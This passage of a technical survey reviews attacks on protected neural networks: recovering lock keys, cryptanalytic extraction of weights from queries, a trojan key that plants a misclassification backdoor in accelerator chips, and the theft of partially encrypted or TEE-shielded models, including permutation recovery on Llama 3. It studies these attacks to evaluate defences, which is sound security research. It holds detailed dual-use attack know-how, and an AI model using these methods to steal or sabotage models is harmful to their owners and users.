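This supports using shuffles instead of sign flips, but the attack still recovered much of the key. A random guess puts one value in each group of 16 in the right place on average, a fidelity of about 6%. At 86% fidelity, only about 36 of the 256 neurons are still out of place. The 38% figure is for the largest key tested, about 28,700 bits, but the paper's headline figure for extra computation, less than 0.1%, is for a 7,168-bit key that protects 2,048 neurons.

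Each attack was limited to two hours (7,200 seconds) on a workstation with one graphics card. The 2024 attack took 6,705 seconds to recover its slowest key on a workstation with the same model of card, from a network far smaller than a language model. Someone trying to steal a valuable model could use many cards for weeks. Li and colleagues do not report whether fidelity was still rising when time ran out, so the 86% and 38% are limits only for two hours of this attack.

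The attack also lacked the checking and correcting steps that made the 2024 attack succeed. Against the ResNet, the full 2024 attack recovered every bit, but learning alone recovered less than 60%. Li and colleagues argue that methods based on the zeros of neurons would fail against LLA, partly because the protected layer is wider than the layer before it. That reason is weak on its own, since the 2024 attack succeeded on three networks that widen in places, and *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) recovers signs in many kinds of widening network without the weights. They also argue that the rotation ties the parts of the key together, so an attacker can't solve for them one at a time. This reason is stronger, but they do not test a correction step that starts from a guess with 86% of the neurons in place.

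### Ways around the shuffle

Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough computing power could use distillation to replace the whole protected block. The attacker would train a new block until the model gave the same outputs as the working copy, and would never need the key. Rusu and colleagues' bypass similarly replaced a secret step while keeping the stolen network around it. In Minitron 4B, the smallest model tested, the protected block's two weight matrices contain about 57 million numbers, or roughly 1.4% of the model. The attacker might not need to replace even that much, because the first matrix is usable as published. Li and colleagues leave this attack to future work, and it is hard to know how much LLA protects a valuable model until someone measures how much computing power the attack needs.

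Attackers may also find the shuffle without any queries if the owner built the locked model from a public one. Collapse, the attack in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, undoes secret permutations by matching each column of the disguised weights to the column of the public weights that points in nearly the same direction. It also uses labelled data, at most 1% of the original training set. Against six ways of disguising weights, the stolen copies averaged about 90% accuracy, compared with 91% when the weights were fully exposed and 62.5% when the attacker had only the public model and the same data.

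LLA's rotation doesn't obviously prevent this. The chip hides only the order of the mixed values, and under LLA's threat model, the attacker has all the other parameters. Someone who knew the public model could apply the same rotation to its weights and look for matching rows. This is an inference that neither paper tests. Keeping the mixing secret as well might help. When the Collapse experiments added secret mixing of rows and columns, the copies' average accuracy fell to 62%, though nobody had adapted the attack to that mixing.

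A secret permutation also has to stay hidden while the model runs. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, attacked a design in which a trusted execution environment holds the permutations and an ordinary graphics processor does the heavy multiplication. The trusted environment adds random noise to the values, shuffles them and passes them to the graphics processor. Generating fresh noise each time increased the time to the first token from 3.6 seconds to 187, so a practical system would combine a few stored noise vectors in random proportions.

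With ten stored vectors, ten all-zero queries are enough to show every direction the noise can take. The attacker can then filter out the noise, send a 1 in each position in turn, and see where it comes out. One layer of Llama 3 8B has 14,336 positions to recover, so the attack takes 14,346 queries. In Saini and colleagues' simulation, this took about 6.2 minutes, and the reconstructed model matched the original's 82.34% accuracy on a mathematics test. The attack does not carry over directly to LLA, which passes values from the multiplication to the shuffle inside the chip, where an attacker shouldn't be able to read them. But it shows that an attacker who can see the values on both sides of a permutation can learn it with one query per position.

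### A wrong key as a backdoor

In all these attacks, the attacker wants the correct key. *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who deliberately installs a wrong one. The lock protects an accelerator chip's design from the factory that makes the chip. The factory produces extra chips, activates them with a wrong key it has chosen, and sells them. The chips seem to work, but they misclassify one kind of input, such as a certain traffic sign or one person's face.

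This is possible because many chip locks resist the SAT attack by making only a few errors under each wrong key. In that attack, the attacker uses a logic solver to find inputs on which the remaining candidate keys give different outputs, then queries a working chip for the correct output. When each wrong key fails on only a few inputs, each query rules out few keys, and the search takes too long. However, someone planting a backdoor also needs a key that causes few errors.

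Xu and colleagues train such a key, which they call a trojan key. They freeze the network's weights, assign wrong labels to the chosen class, and adjust only the key until the network gives those labels. The attacker needs a working chip whose test circuits reveal the inputs and outputs of individual neurons, but doesn't need to know the weights.

They simulated this on three networks, each with one locked neuron. For the largest, a 29-layer ResNeXt trained on CIFAR-10, the trojan key reduced accuracy on the chosen class by 74 percentage points, averaged over two choices of class. Accuracy on the other classes fell by an average of 1.7 points. The backdoor was less precise in the smallest network. In one test, accuracy fell by 37.4 points on the chosen class and by 22 points on another.

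The attacker has little control over which wrong answer the network gives. When Xu and colleagues tried to steer the errors of an 18-layer ResNet towards a particular wrong class, the share of pictures given that label rose by an average of 1.15 percentage points. The key determines when the locked neuron makes an error, but not how large the error is. A factory could therefore use such a key to stop a camera from recognising someone, but would struggle to make it mistake an intruder for a particular employee.

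The backdoor is also fairly easy to detect. It lowers accuracy by 74 points on one of the ten classes and by 1.7 points on each of the others, or about nine points overall, which a buyer would notice by running an ordinary test set on the chip. Xu and colleagues suggest that a better attack would target a feature found in only a few pictures, which such a test could miss. They tested only locks that cause rare errors, so it is unclear whether anyone could find a similar key for HPNN or LLA.

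## Copying the model from its outputs

The attackers who recovered HPNN keys had the locked weights and a working chip, while a customer of an online service sees only the model's outputs. But the service applies the correct key to every query, so each output is a value of $f(x,k^*)$, and a copy that reproduces those outputs needs no key.

### How close a copy has to be

An accurate copy does the same task about as well as the original. A faithful copy also gives the same answers, including the wrong ones. Two classifiers that each label 90% of pictures correctly can disagree on 20% of them if their errors fall on different pictures. The closest copy has the same parameters as the original, so it produces exactly the same scores for every input.

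Even that copy may have different parameters from the original. An attacker can reorder a layer's neurons, or double a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, without changing any score. If the service returns only labels, multiplying all the scores by a positive constant doesn't change the output either. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, give these ambiguities as one reason why agreement between two models doesn't show that an attacker has recovered the parameters. In their experiments, a method that got more of the neurons' signs wrong still produced copies whose predictions agreed closely with the original's.

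An attacker who wants adversarial examples doesn't need the original model's parameters, but does need a copy that responds to small changes in much the same way. Agreement on ordinary pictures doesn't guarantee this. Suppose two pixels are always equal in ordinary pictures, and the original decides by the first and the copy by the second. The models agree on every ordinary picture, but PGD on the copy changes only the second pixel, which the original ignores. A copy that agreed with the original less often on ordinary pictures could be more useful to the attacker if it relied on the same pixels. An exact copy avoids this problem because it has the same gradients as the original.

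### Reading the weights from kinks

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats copying a model exactly as a codebreaking problem. A good cipher must protect its key even from someone who chooses the messages it encrypts, and cryptographers took decades to learn how to design such ciphers. Nobody designs neural networks to resist this kind of attack, so the paper argues that it would be very surprising if the networks resisted it anyway.

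The attack relies on the fact that a ReLU network's score is piecewise linear along any straight line through the input space, with kinks where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker knows the architecture, can send any real numbers as input, and sees the full score, computed in 64-bit arithmetic.

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, whose score is

$$f(x)=2\max(0,\;x_1+3x_2-2)+\max(0,\;-x_1+x_2+5).$$

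The attacker, who doesn't know any of these numbers, can find them in four steps:

1. Find the kinks. With $x_2=0$ and $x_1$ rising from 0 to 10, the slope of the score is $-1$, then 1, then 2. Repeated halving of the interval finds the changes at $x_1=2$ and $x_1=5$.
2. Read the weight ratios. On either side of a kink, the attacker measures the slope with respect to each input. At $(2,0)$ the slopes go from $(-1,1)$ to $(1,7)$, a change of $(2,6)$. Only one neuron has switched, so its second weight must be three times its first. Its sum is zero at the kink, which gives the bias, and the result is $x_1+3x_2-2$. At $(5,0)$ the change is $(1,-1)$, which gives $x_1-x_2-5$.
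3. Resolve the signs. The second result could be the neuron's sum or its negative. The attacker steps from $(5,0)$ in a direction that changes $x_1-x_2$ but not $x_1+3x_2$. At $(5.75,-0.25)$ the score is still 6, and at $(4.25,0.25)$ it is 7. The neuron is therefore active where $x_1-x_2-5$ is negative, and its true sum is $-x_1+x_2+5$. The same test at $(2,0)$ confirms the sign of the first result.
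4. Peel off the layer. The attacker can now compute both hidden values for any input, and the score is a linear function of them. Three suitable queries give the output weights, 2 and 1, and the output bias, 0.

The attack on HPNN used the same sign test. The attacker already had the weights from the file, so the attack could start at the third step, without the queries used in the first two.

Deeper networks are harder to copy because a kink could come from any layer. The attacker runs the first-layer calculation at every kink. Kinks from the same first-layer neuron give matching weight ratios, while those from deeper neurons rarely do. In later layers the attacker can't change one hidden value at a time, so they probe in random directions and solve a system of equations. On average, half of the preceding neurons are inactive at any kink, and the attacker can't learn their weights from it,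 so they must combine partial results from several kinks. Numerical errors also grow from layer to layer. An error of about $10^{-6}$ in the first layer became $10^{-4}$ in the second, which could prevent recovery of the third, so Carlini and colleagues added a step that refines the recovered weights.

This method copied an MNIST network with 128 hidden neurons and about 100,000 parameters in less than an hour, using $2^{21.5}$ (about 3 million) queries. The copy's scores were all within $2^{-25}$ of the original's. A network with two hidden layers and 4,020 parameters took about 370,000 queries. The Square Attack, as AprilPyone and Kiya ran it, would use 3 million queries to attack about 1,500 pictures, whereas an attacker with the copy needs no further queries, however many pictures they attack.

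### How far extraction reaches in late 2026

The 2020 attack generally took exponential time to find the signs, and in practice it worked only up to about three layers. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) found that part of the problem was in an earlier step, recovering the weight ratios. Some systems of equations contained too little information, and kinks from deeper layers could be mistaken for kinks from the layer under attack. After fixing both problems, they copied networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When each layer had 16 neurons, the attack failed at the seventh layer.

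The CIFAR-10 copy contained 99.9% of the weights that could affect the output, but more than a quarter of the test inputs were affected by at least one missing weight. One missing weight in the fourth layer affected 23% of the inputs. These inputs were random points with values between -1,000 and 1,000, so the share of real pictures affected could be quite different.

If the service returns only labels, the attacker can't see the score bend, but the boundary between two labels also bends where a neuron switches. The attacker finds points where the label changes, follows the boundary and collects the bends. Until recently, the sign step needed too many queries for a complete attack of this kind on a trained deep network. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* gets the signs from the bends already collected, by comparing the boundary's direction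 on either side of each bend. On networks with four hidden layers of 16 neurons, the attack recovered every hidden neuron. The copies with six hidden layers lacked one to three neurons that random noise almost never activates, though real pictures might.

Convolutional networks can also be copied. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5 from labels alone in less than 13 hours. A convolutional layer applies the same filter across the whole picture, so bends from many neurons give information about the same few weights. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, removed the assumption that the attacker knows the architecture. The recovered weight vectors are zero outside the patch of the picture that a filter reads,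 which reveals the filter's size and spacing. Their attack recovered the architecture of every small convolutional network they tested, using either scores or labels.

| Target | Outputs | Queries | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer of 128, MNIST (Carlini and colleagues) | Score | 3 million | Whole network |
| 8 hidden layers of 8, CIFAR-10 (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues) | Scores | 930 million | All the relevant weights for 73% of random inputs |
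| 4 hidden layers of 16, MNIST (*End-to-End Hard-Label*) | Label | 5.3 billion | All neurons |
| 6 hidden layers of 16, MNIST (*End-to-End Hard-Label*) | Label | 106 billion | All but three neurons |
| LeNet-5 (Chen and colleagues) | Label | 2.1 billion | Convolutional layers |

Hiding the scores therefore doesn't prevent extraction, but extraction then takes a very large number of queries. A service that answered 1,000 queries a second would need two months to answer 5.3 billion and more than three years to answer 106 billion. The networks are also tiny. The one with four hidden layers of 16 neurons has about 13,500 parameters, while the vision transformer that MaungMaung and colleagues retrained with a key has 86.57 million.

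Greater depth may be a more fundamental obstacle. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that a single neuron that is almost always active can halt a label-only attack unless the attacker recovers its parameters. Finding an input at which such a neuron switches off becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. The paper proposes recovering these neurons from bends in the next layer, but no such neurons appeared in the 2026 end-to-end experiments, so those results don't show how well the method works in a complete attack.

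Cryptanalysts have also studied recurrent networks (Wei, Lei and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Feedforward Networks*) and attention, the central component of transformers (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models*). *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that, under ideal conditions, queries can efficiently recover all the parameters of an attention layer with a single head. With several heads, different parameters can give the same function, so no number of queries can identify the original ones. This protects the owner's exact weights, but an attacker may still be able to copy the function, which is enough for adversarial attacks.

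### Why a key or encrypted inference doesn't prevent it

Extraction recovers the function that the service computes, so the copy can include the key's effect without the attacker learning the key. Suppose the second neuron in the worked example belonged to an HPNN model, with $x_1-x_2-5$ in the file and a key bit of 1. The attacker would recover $-x_1+x_2+5$, the neuron as it works with the correct key, without needing to know what the file contained.

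For some input keys, too, the number of possible keys has no effect on the work required to copy the model. As with the secret patch embeddings, a pixel shuffle followed by a linear first layer is equivalent to a different first layer that reads unscrambled pictures, and the attacker recovers that layer. Bit flipping only changes the signs of some first-layer weights and adjusts the bias.

Other designs would make this method harder to use. FFX encryption turns neighbouring pixel values into unrelated numbers, so the score has no straight pieces to follow at the encrypted positions. LINAC trains a small network on each picture, which isn't a piecewise linear operation. A random ensemble gives different answers to the same query, so the attacker would first have to separate its networks. An attacker using this method would face these obstacles even if the owner published the key, because they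 come from the form of the transformation or from randomness.

Homomorphic encryption doesn't help much either. It hides the picture from the server, but the customer decrypts the result, so an attacker who is a customer still receives the scores needed to copy the model. Carlini and colleagues include such encrypted services among the settings their oracle represents. They note that the usual guarantee for encrypted inference doesn't cover what the predictions reveal about the model, which designers often assume is very little.

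Encrypted computation can still obstruct the attack by accident. Many homomorphic schemes handle only addition and multiplication efficiently, so designers often replace ReLU with a polynomial, which has no kinks. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues said that any activation function that isn't piecewise linear would stop their attack. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (2026), Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues extended extraction to smooth functions and concluded that neither using a smooth activation function nor keeping it secret protects a model effectively.

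Ordinary limits on a service may be a bigger obstacle. An attacker who measures slopes wants to change an input by a tiny amount, but a service that accepts only 8-bit pictures allows no change smaller than 1/255 of the full range. The service's owner could also round the scores, which hides the small differences that the original attack measures. Rounding isn't a complete defense, though, since a 2026 student project at MIT recovered models with rounded outputs by measuring slopes over longer intervals.

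### Defences built into the network

Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga (2020), in *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models*, proposed inserting small convolutional networks between the original model's layers to hide its real kinks among false ones. Each inserted network takes some of the previous layer's values and returns almost the same values, so the predictions hardly change, but its neurons add kinks that the attacker has to distinguish from the real ones.

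Training a network simply to copy its input tends either to shift the values to a range where every ReLU is active, which leaves the new kinks far from any ordinary input, or to place the new kinks almost on top of existing ones. Chabanne and colleagues therefore train the inserted networks to add a little random-looking noise, and they restrict some of the networks' parameters.

They argue that the extra layers make extraction more complex. This argument was strong when attacks reached only three layers and each inserted network had four. It is weaker now that Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues have reached eight, at least for narrow networks. The attacker also doesn't need to tell false kinks from real ones, because a copy that includes the inserted networks gives the same answers as the protected model.

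Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, took the opposite approach and made the real neurons harder to tell apart. Their method, TraintoDefend, adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}\|W_i-W_j\|_2^2.$$

$W_i$ and $W_j$ are the weights of two neurons in the same layer, the sum runs over selected pairs, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If similar neurons switch at the same time, the change in slope at a kink mixes their weights. Extraction proceeds layer by layer, so protecting the first layer should block it. Kurian and Aysu reported that existing attacks failed to extract their protected models within 48 hours. When NC State (2025) announced the work, Aysu said that attackers "will eventually find a way around" security measures.

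About a year later, in November 2026, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, examined why the earlier attacks had failed, using six protected MNIST networks that Kurian and Aysu had released. They first checked whether similar neurons switch together. Around the kinks the attack found, no probe with a step of $10^{-4.5}$ or less switched more than one first-layer neuron. With a step of $10^{-4}$, multiple first-layer neurons switched together in only one of the six networks, for 15 of about 300,000 probes.

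The failure came from a later step, in which the attacker sorts the measurements by neuron. The old rule assigned two measurements to the same neuron if enough of their weight ratios matched, and the threshold was only ten for a network with 784 inputs. Similar neurons easily pass that test, and one false match merges two groups. In the protected network with 64 neurons per layer, the rule made 50,074 false matches and put all 64 first-layer neurons into one group. It made no false matches in the corresponding unprotected network.

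Wu and colleagues' replacement, SimBreak, applies two stricter tests. The first finds the single scale that best fits one set of weights to the other, using every weight present in both measurements, and rejects the match if the remaining difference is too large. The second checks that the biases agree under the same scale. For example, the weights $(2,4,6)$ are exactly twice $(1,2,3)$, so the first test would accept them as the same neuron. But if their biases are 10 and 7, the second test rejects the match, because 10 is not twice 7.

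| Hidden layers of the protected network | First-layer neurons recovered, old rule | SimBreak | Largest relative error with SimBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 0% | 100% | $2^{-24.04}$ |
| 2 of 16 | 0% | 100% | $2^{-23.81}$ |
| 2 of 32 | 0% | 100% | $2^{-23.66}$ |
| 2 of 64 | 0% | 100% | $2^{-22.27}$ |
| 3 of 16 | 0% | 100% | $2^{-23.83}$ |
| 8 of 16 | 0% | 100% | $2^{-23.98}$ |

SimBreak needs the scores, and the experiments didn't produce complete copies, since they recovered the first layer only up to scale and sign. But TraintoDefend is supposed to protect that layer. If the owner has protected no other layer, an attacker who gets past the first one faces the same problem as with an ordinary network.

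Wu and colleagues point out that training two neurons to be exactly alike wouldn't make the defence work, because the attacker could then use one recovered neuron for both. The 48-hour result measured how long an unmodified attack would fail. The early tests of input keys were similarly limited, because they used only guessed keys.

### Training a copy on the answers

An attacker can avoid all this geometry by sending the service many pictures, recording its answers, and training a new network $c_\theta$ to give the same ones:

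$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[L\big(c_\theta(x),\,f(x,k^*)\big)\big].$$

Copying a model from its outputs is a form of distillation. It works with labels or scores, doesn't require the original's architecture, and uses ordinary 8-bit pictures. Small amounts of rounding or noise shouldn't matter much. Against a keyed model, the attacker trains the copy on unscrambled pictures, so it has to learn the combined effect of the key and the network. However, the copy isn't guaranteed to agree with the original away from the training pictures, where adversarial examples lie.

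Biswas and colleagues compared distillation with a hybrid method that first recovers some of the weights and then trains the rest on the original's labels. The hybrid's copies of two fully connected CIFAR-10 networks agreed with the originals on 56.40% and 58.29% of inputs, and behaved more like the originals than distilled copies did on three measures. But the hybrid had an advantage, because its extraction stage used gradients, hidden values and some of the original's parameters, none of which a customer would have. Agreement was between 98.9% and 99.9% on very small artificial networks. An attacker with this extra access therefore got only rough copies of the CIFAR-10 networks, though a rough copy may be enough to prepare adversarial examples.

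The extraction experiments in this section all targeted networks without a key. *Navigating the Deep*, the label-only attack and SimBreak measure errors in the recovered weights or scores, or agreement on random inputs. None of them tests whether adversarial examples made on the copy also fool the original. That test hardly matters when the recovered weights are accurate, because the gradients will be accurate too, but it matters a great deal for a distilled copy, since agreement with the original doesn't show whether adversarial examples will transfer.

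The closest evidence on keyed models comes from surrogates trained on true labels instead of the target's outputs. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary network fooled Tanaka and colleagues' $4\times4$ shuffling model almost every time, but in Rusu and colleagues' tests, examples made on an ordinary classifier did much less damage to LINAC. A copy trained on the keyed model's outputs would also learn some of its mistakes, which might make attacks transfer better or might only make the copy less accurate.

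A direct test would be to train two surrogates with the same architecture on the same pictures, one using the keyed model's outputs as labels and the other using the true labels, and compare how often their adversarial examples fool the keyed model. If the surrogate trained on the keyed model's outputs did no better, access to that model would have given the attacker little more than a way to label pictures.

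## When only part of the model is hidden

Many devices protect only some of a model's layers or weights and leave the rest in ordinary memory. A device's owner who tries to copy the model therefore starts with some of its weights, while a customer who copies a model from its outputs starts with none.

Some systems hide only part of a model because protecting all of it is slow. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that running a whole network in a trusted execution environment can make it up to 50 times slower. Some graphics processors have a protected mode, but one costs about $30,000, compared with less than $2,000 for a fast consumer card, according to *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Encrypting the weights in memory is slow too. In *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zuo, Hua and colleagues, 2020), the memory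 bus carries over 160 gigabytes a second, but an encryption engine handles only about 8. In the paper's simulations, encrypting everything made inference take 39% to 60% longer.

Like designers of weight locks, those who protect only part of a model claim that the exposed part helps an attacker little more than querying the device would.

### Transfer against the share of weights encrypted

Zuo and colleagues tested this claim on three CIFAR-10 networks by comparing attackers with and without the exposed weights. Their design, SEAL, ranks groups of weights within each layer by the sum of their absolute values and encrypts the highest-ranked groups. It also encrypts the activations that those weights multiply, since anyone who saw a layer's inputs $X$ and outputs $Y$ could solve $Y=X\omega$ for the weights $\omega$. SEAL always fully encrypts four layers near the two ends of the network.

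The attacker had 5,000 pictures, generated 40,000 more from them, and used the device to label the new ones. The attacker then built a substitute network by keeping the exposed weights fixed and training the rest, and used it to make 1,000 adversarial examples, each aimed at a particular wrong label. When the attacker had no weights, about 20% of these examples also fooled the original model. The rate was about the same, or lower, when SEAL encrypted at least half the weights, but it rose quickly once the encrypted share fell below 40%. Zuo and colleagues therefore chose to encrypt 50%, which makes inference only 5% to 7% slower.

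When SEAL encrypted 40% of the weights, the substitute's accuracy had already fallen to that of a copy made without any weights. Making the copy too inaccurate for a pirate therefore took slightly less encryption than making its adversarial examples ineffective. This is expected if an attacker can use a worse copy than a pirate can.

The rates *below* 20% point to a weakness in the test, because an attacker who can ignore the exposed weights can't do worse by having them. Zuo and colleagues suggest that the fixed, unimportant weights interfered with training. An attacker could avoid this by starting from the exposed weights and letting training change all of them. The 50% threshold might then be too low.

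The threshold also depends on the kind of network. In *TT-SEAL*, Min, Jeon and colleagues (2026) applied the same rule to a network compressed by tensor-train decomposition, which replaces a large array of weights with a product of smaller ones called cores. The uncompressed ResNet-18 needed about 50% encryption to lower the substitute's accuracy to the level seen with full encryption, but for the compressed network even 90% was not enough. *TT-SEAL* attributes this to the lack of redundancy in compressed networks, where each remaining parameter matters more.

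The paper's own method measures each core's importance by how strongly it affects the network's loss and outputs, then encrypts the smallest set whose total importance reaches a threshold. The table shows the percentage of images that the original network misclassified at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Compressed network | Parameters encrypted | No attack | Only the first and last layers encrypted | Chosen cores encrypted | Everything encrypted |
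|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.89% | 6.51 | 98.80 | 13.82 | 13.83 |
| MobileNetV2 | 15.92% | 7.88 | 89.43 | 14.69 | 14.80 |
| VGG-16 | 6.46% | 7.85 | 15.02 | 9.34 | 8.64 |

Encrypting a well-chosen 5% of ResNet-18 worked as well as encrypting all of it, and reduced decryption from 58% of inference time to 2.76%. Seven other methods of preparing the adversarial examples gave the same pattern.

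But the attack in the last column is weak. It raised the fully encrypted ResNet-18's error by only about seven percentage points. The Square Attack, which needs only scores, fools ordinary CIFAR-10 networks almost every time. Min and colleagues allow their attacker to see scores, so a better query attack would raise the error above 13.83% even with full encryption. Their result shows that the exposed 95% didn't help this attacker, who filled in the missing weights with random numbers and trained from there. The VGG-16 row is also suspicious, because an attacker who has nearly all the weights of an undefended network should fool it far more than 15% of the time.

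Much less encryption is enough to ruin a stolen file if nobody tries to repair it. *AdvParams* (2021) reports a large loss of accuracy from encrypting an extremely small number of parameters, with the altered values kept inside each layer's normal range so that they are hard to spot. This helps against a thief who runs the file as it is, but it gives little idea of how much to encrypt against someone who retrains it.

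### Attacking through the exposed layers

Schlögl and Böhme's *eNNclave* hides only the last layers of a network. The full network is $f(x)=c(\varphi(x))$, where $\varphi$ is the exposed part and $c$ is the hidden classifier. The classifier receives only the feature map $\varphi(x)$, the array of values that the exposed layers produce. If an attacker can alter a picture of a submarine until its feature map equals that of a picture of a safe, the classifier must give both pictures the same label, whatever its weights are.

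Yoshida and Fujino (2021), in *Model Evasion Attacks Against Partially Encrypted Deep Neural Networks*, turned this into an attack. The attacker collects $S$ *guide images* $x_1,\dots,x_S$ from the class they want the network to report, and searches for the permitted change $d$ that minimises

$$\Big\|\varphi(x+d)-\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\varphi(x_s)\Big\|^2.$$

Nothing in this formula depends on $c$, so the attacker needs neither the hidden weights nor any queries.

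They first tested it on a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet, with all 13 convolutional layers exposed and the three final layers hidden. With one guide image, about 80% of the altered pictures received the intended wrong label. With 40 guides, the success rate rose to about 98%, and most of that improvement came from the first five. In one case, the attack failed to get a submarine labeled as a safe when it used individual guides, but succeeded when it used the average of five. Averaging probably helps because it cancels out details peculiar to each guide, such as the background. If the attacker only wanted some wrong label, the number of guides made no difference, and the attack reduced accuracy about as much as an attack on the whole network.

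These experiments allowed changes of up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than six times the usual 8/255. At small limits, the targeted attack was less successful than one that used the whole network.

Yoshida and Fujino then varied the number of exposed layers in a traffic-sign classifier, also a VGG-16, that classified 90.3% of ordinary pictures correctly. An attacker could more easily make the model give a chosen wrong label when more than nine layers were exposed. With only a few exposed, the attacker had trouble lowering accuracy, but even an attack based on the first layer alone worked better than random noise. In *eNNclave*, the exposed layers come unchanged from a public model, so an attacker who identifies that model can get them without reading anything from the device.

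Hiding every weight doesn't stop the attack if the feature maps remain visible. Some designs load one layer at a time into protected hardware and store the intermediate results outside it. Yoshida and Fujino considered a version that leaves those results unencrypted. Their attacker raises and lowers each pixel value in turn, runs the device after each change, and keeps the change that brings the feature map closer to the guides. This worked about as well as using the exposed weights. It takes two runs per value, or about 300,000 runs for a 224 × 224 colour image, which is slow but possible for someone who owns the device.

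The chapter concludes that both the parameters and the intermediate feature maps need to be hidden. That seems right for designs like these, though the experiments don't include an attack that uses only the device's final labels, which any customer can see. Including one would show how much access to the feature maps helps an attacker.

An owner could instead hide the early layers and expose the later ones. The attacker would then be in a position like that in Rusu and colleagues' bypass experiments, where the attacker trained a new front end for a stolen network. The difference is that the missing part would be ordinary layers rather than a keyed transformation.

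### A few leaked bits of every weight

In *DeepSteal*, Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who learns a little about nearly every weight. The attack uses rowhammer, a hardware fault in which repeated access to one row of memory flips bits in a neighbouring row. Whether a vulnerable bit flips depends on the bits directly above and below it, so an attacker who places their own data beside the victim's can infer the victim's bits by watching which of their own bits flip.

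The networks stored each weight in eight bits. The first bit gives the sign, and each further bit halves the range of possible values. Suppose weights run from −128 to 127. If the attacker knows that a weight starts with 01, it must lie between 64 and 127. Rakin and colleagues trained a substitute that keeps each weight within its known range and adds a penalty for straying from the middle:

$$L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_l\big\|W^l-W^l_{\text{mean}}\big\|.$$

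Here $W^l$ contains the substitute's weights in layer $l$, $W^l_{\text{mean}}$ contains the midpoints of their ranges, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The attacker knew the architecture and had 4,096 labelled CIFAR-10 images, about 8% of the training set, but saw no outputs from the victim.

The table gives the victim's accuracy, in percent, on adversarial examples that PGD prepared on the substitute, with a limit of about 8/255.

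| What the attacker knew about the weights | Time to collect it | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture only | – | 62.58 | 63.53 | 62.08 |
| First bits, 1,500 rounds | 3.9 days | 54.80 | 55.14 | 58.27 |
| First bits, 3,000 rounds | 7.8 days | 12.49 | 7.61 | 37.60 |
| First bits, 4,000 rounds | 10.4 days | 2.21 | 2.12 | 26.44 |
| All usable bits, 4,000 rounds | 17.3 days | 1.89 | 1.69 | 17.20 |
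| Everything | – | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.63 |

After 4,000 rounds, the attacker had about 90% of the first bits, or 11.52% of all the bits in the model. Using only those, the attacker reduced both ResNets to about 2% accuracy, almost as low as with full knowledge. VGG-11's accuracy fell less.

Hiding half the weights seemed to be enough in SEAL, but the attacker in *DeepSteal* succeeded without 88% of the bits. Although the attackers and training methods also differ, the main reason is probably which information is missing. SEAL hides the largest weights completely, whereas *DeepSteal* recovers the sign of nearly every weight, including the large ones. The percentage of data hidden is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which data it covers.

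On the traffic-sign dataset, a substitute's agreement with the victim on clean pictures was a poor predictor of how well its adversarial examples worked. A substitute trained with the architecture alone agreed with the victim on 98.01% of clean pictures, and its adversarial examples left the victim 68.28% accurate. Adding the leaked bits raised agreement only to 98.77%, but the victim's accuracy under attack fell to 43.5%.

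Rakin and colleagues attacked unencrypted memory. If the device encrypted its weights before storing them, the same fault would reveal encrypted bits, which should be useless without the key.

### Filling the gap with a public model

The attackers of SEAL and *TT-SEAL* started the hidden weights from random numbers. In practice, owners often build a private model by fine-tuning a public one, and most weights change only slightly. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker can take advantage of this in three steps:

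1. Work out the architecture and download a public pre-trained model with the same one.
2. Copy the exposed private weights into it, leaving the public weights wherever the private ones are hidden.
3. Fine-tune the result on pictures that the device has labelled, numbering less than 1% of the private training set.

The experiments covered five ways of splitting a network between a trusted execution environment and an open graphics processor, using the settings recommended in each design's own paper. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the stolen copy of a ResNet-18. It also gives the ratio to the result of an attack without any private weights, averaged over three networks and four datasets.

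| What the trusted environment protects | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.91 | 81.63 | 4.28 |
| Last layer (DarkneTZ) | 87.55 | 70.11 | 3.92 |
| First four layers (Serdab) | 93.94 | 78.01 | 4.03 |
| Largest 1% of weights (Magnitude) | 89.92 | 74.84 | 3.91 |
| Random 20% of layers, with the rest rescaled (SOTER) | 92.61 | 79.28 | 3.76 |
| Non-linear layers, with the rest disguised (ShadowNet) | 91.58 | 78.51 | 4.28 |
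| Private slices (TEESlice) | 31.40 | 10.90 | 1.23 |
| Everything | 19.88 | 15.41 | 1.00 |

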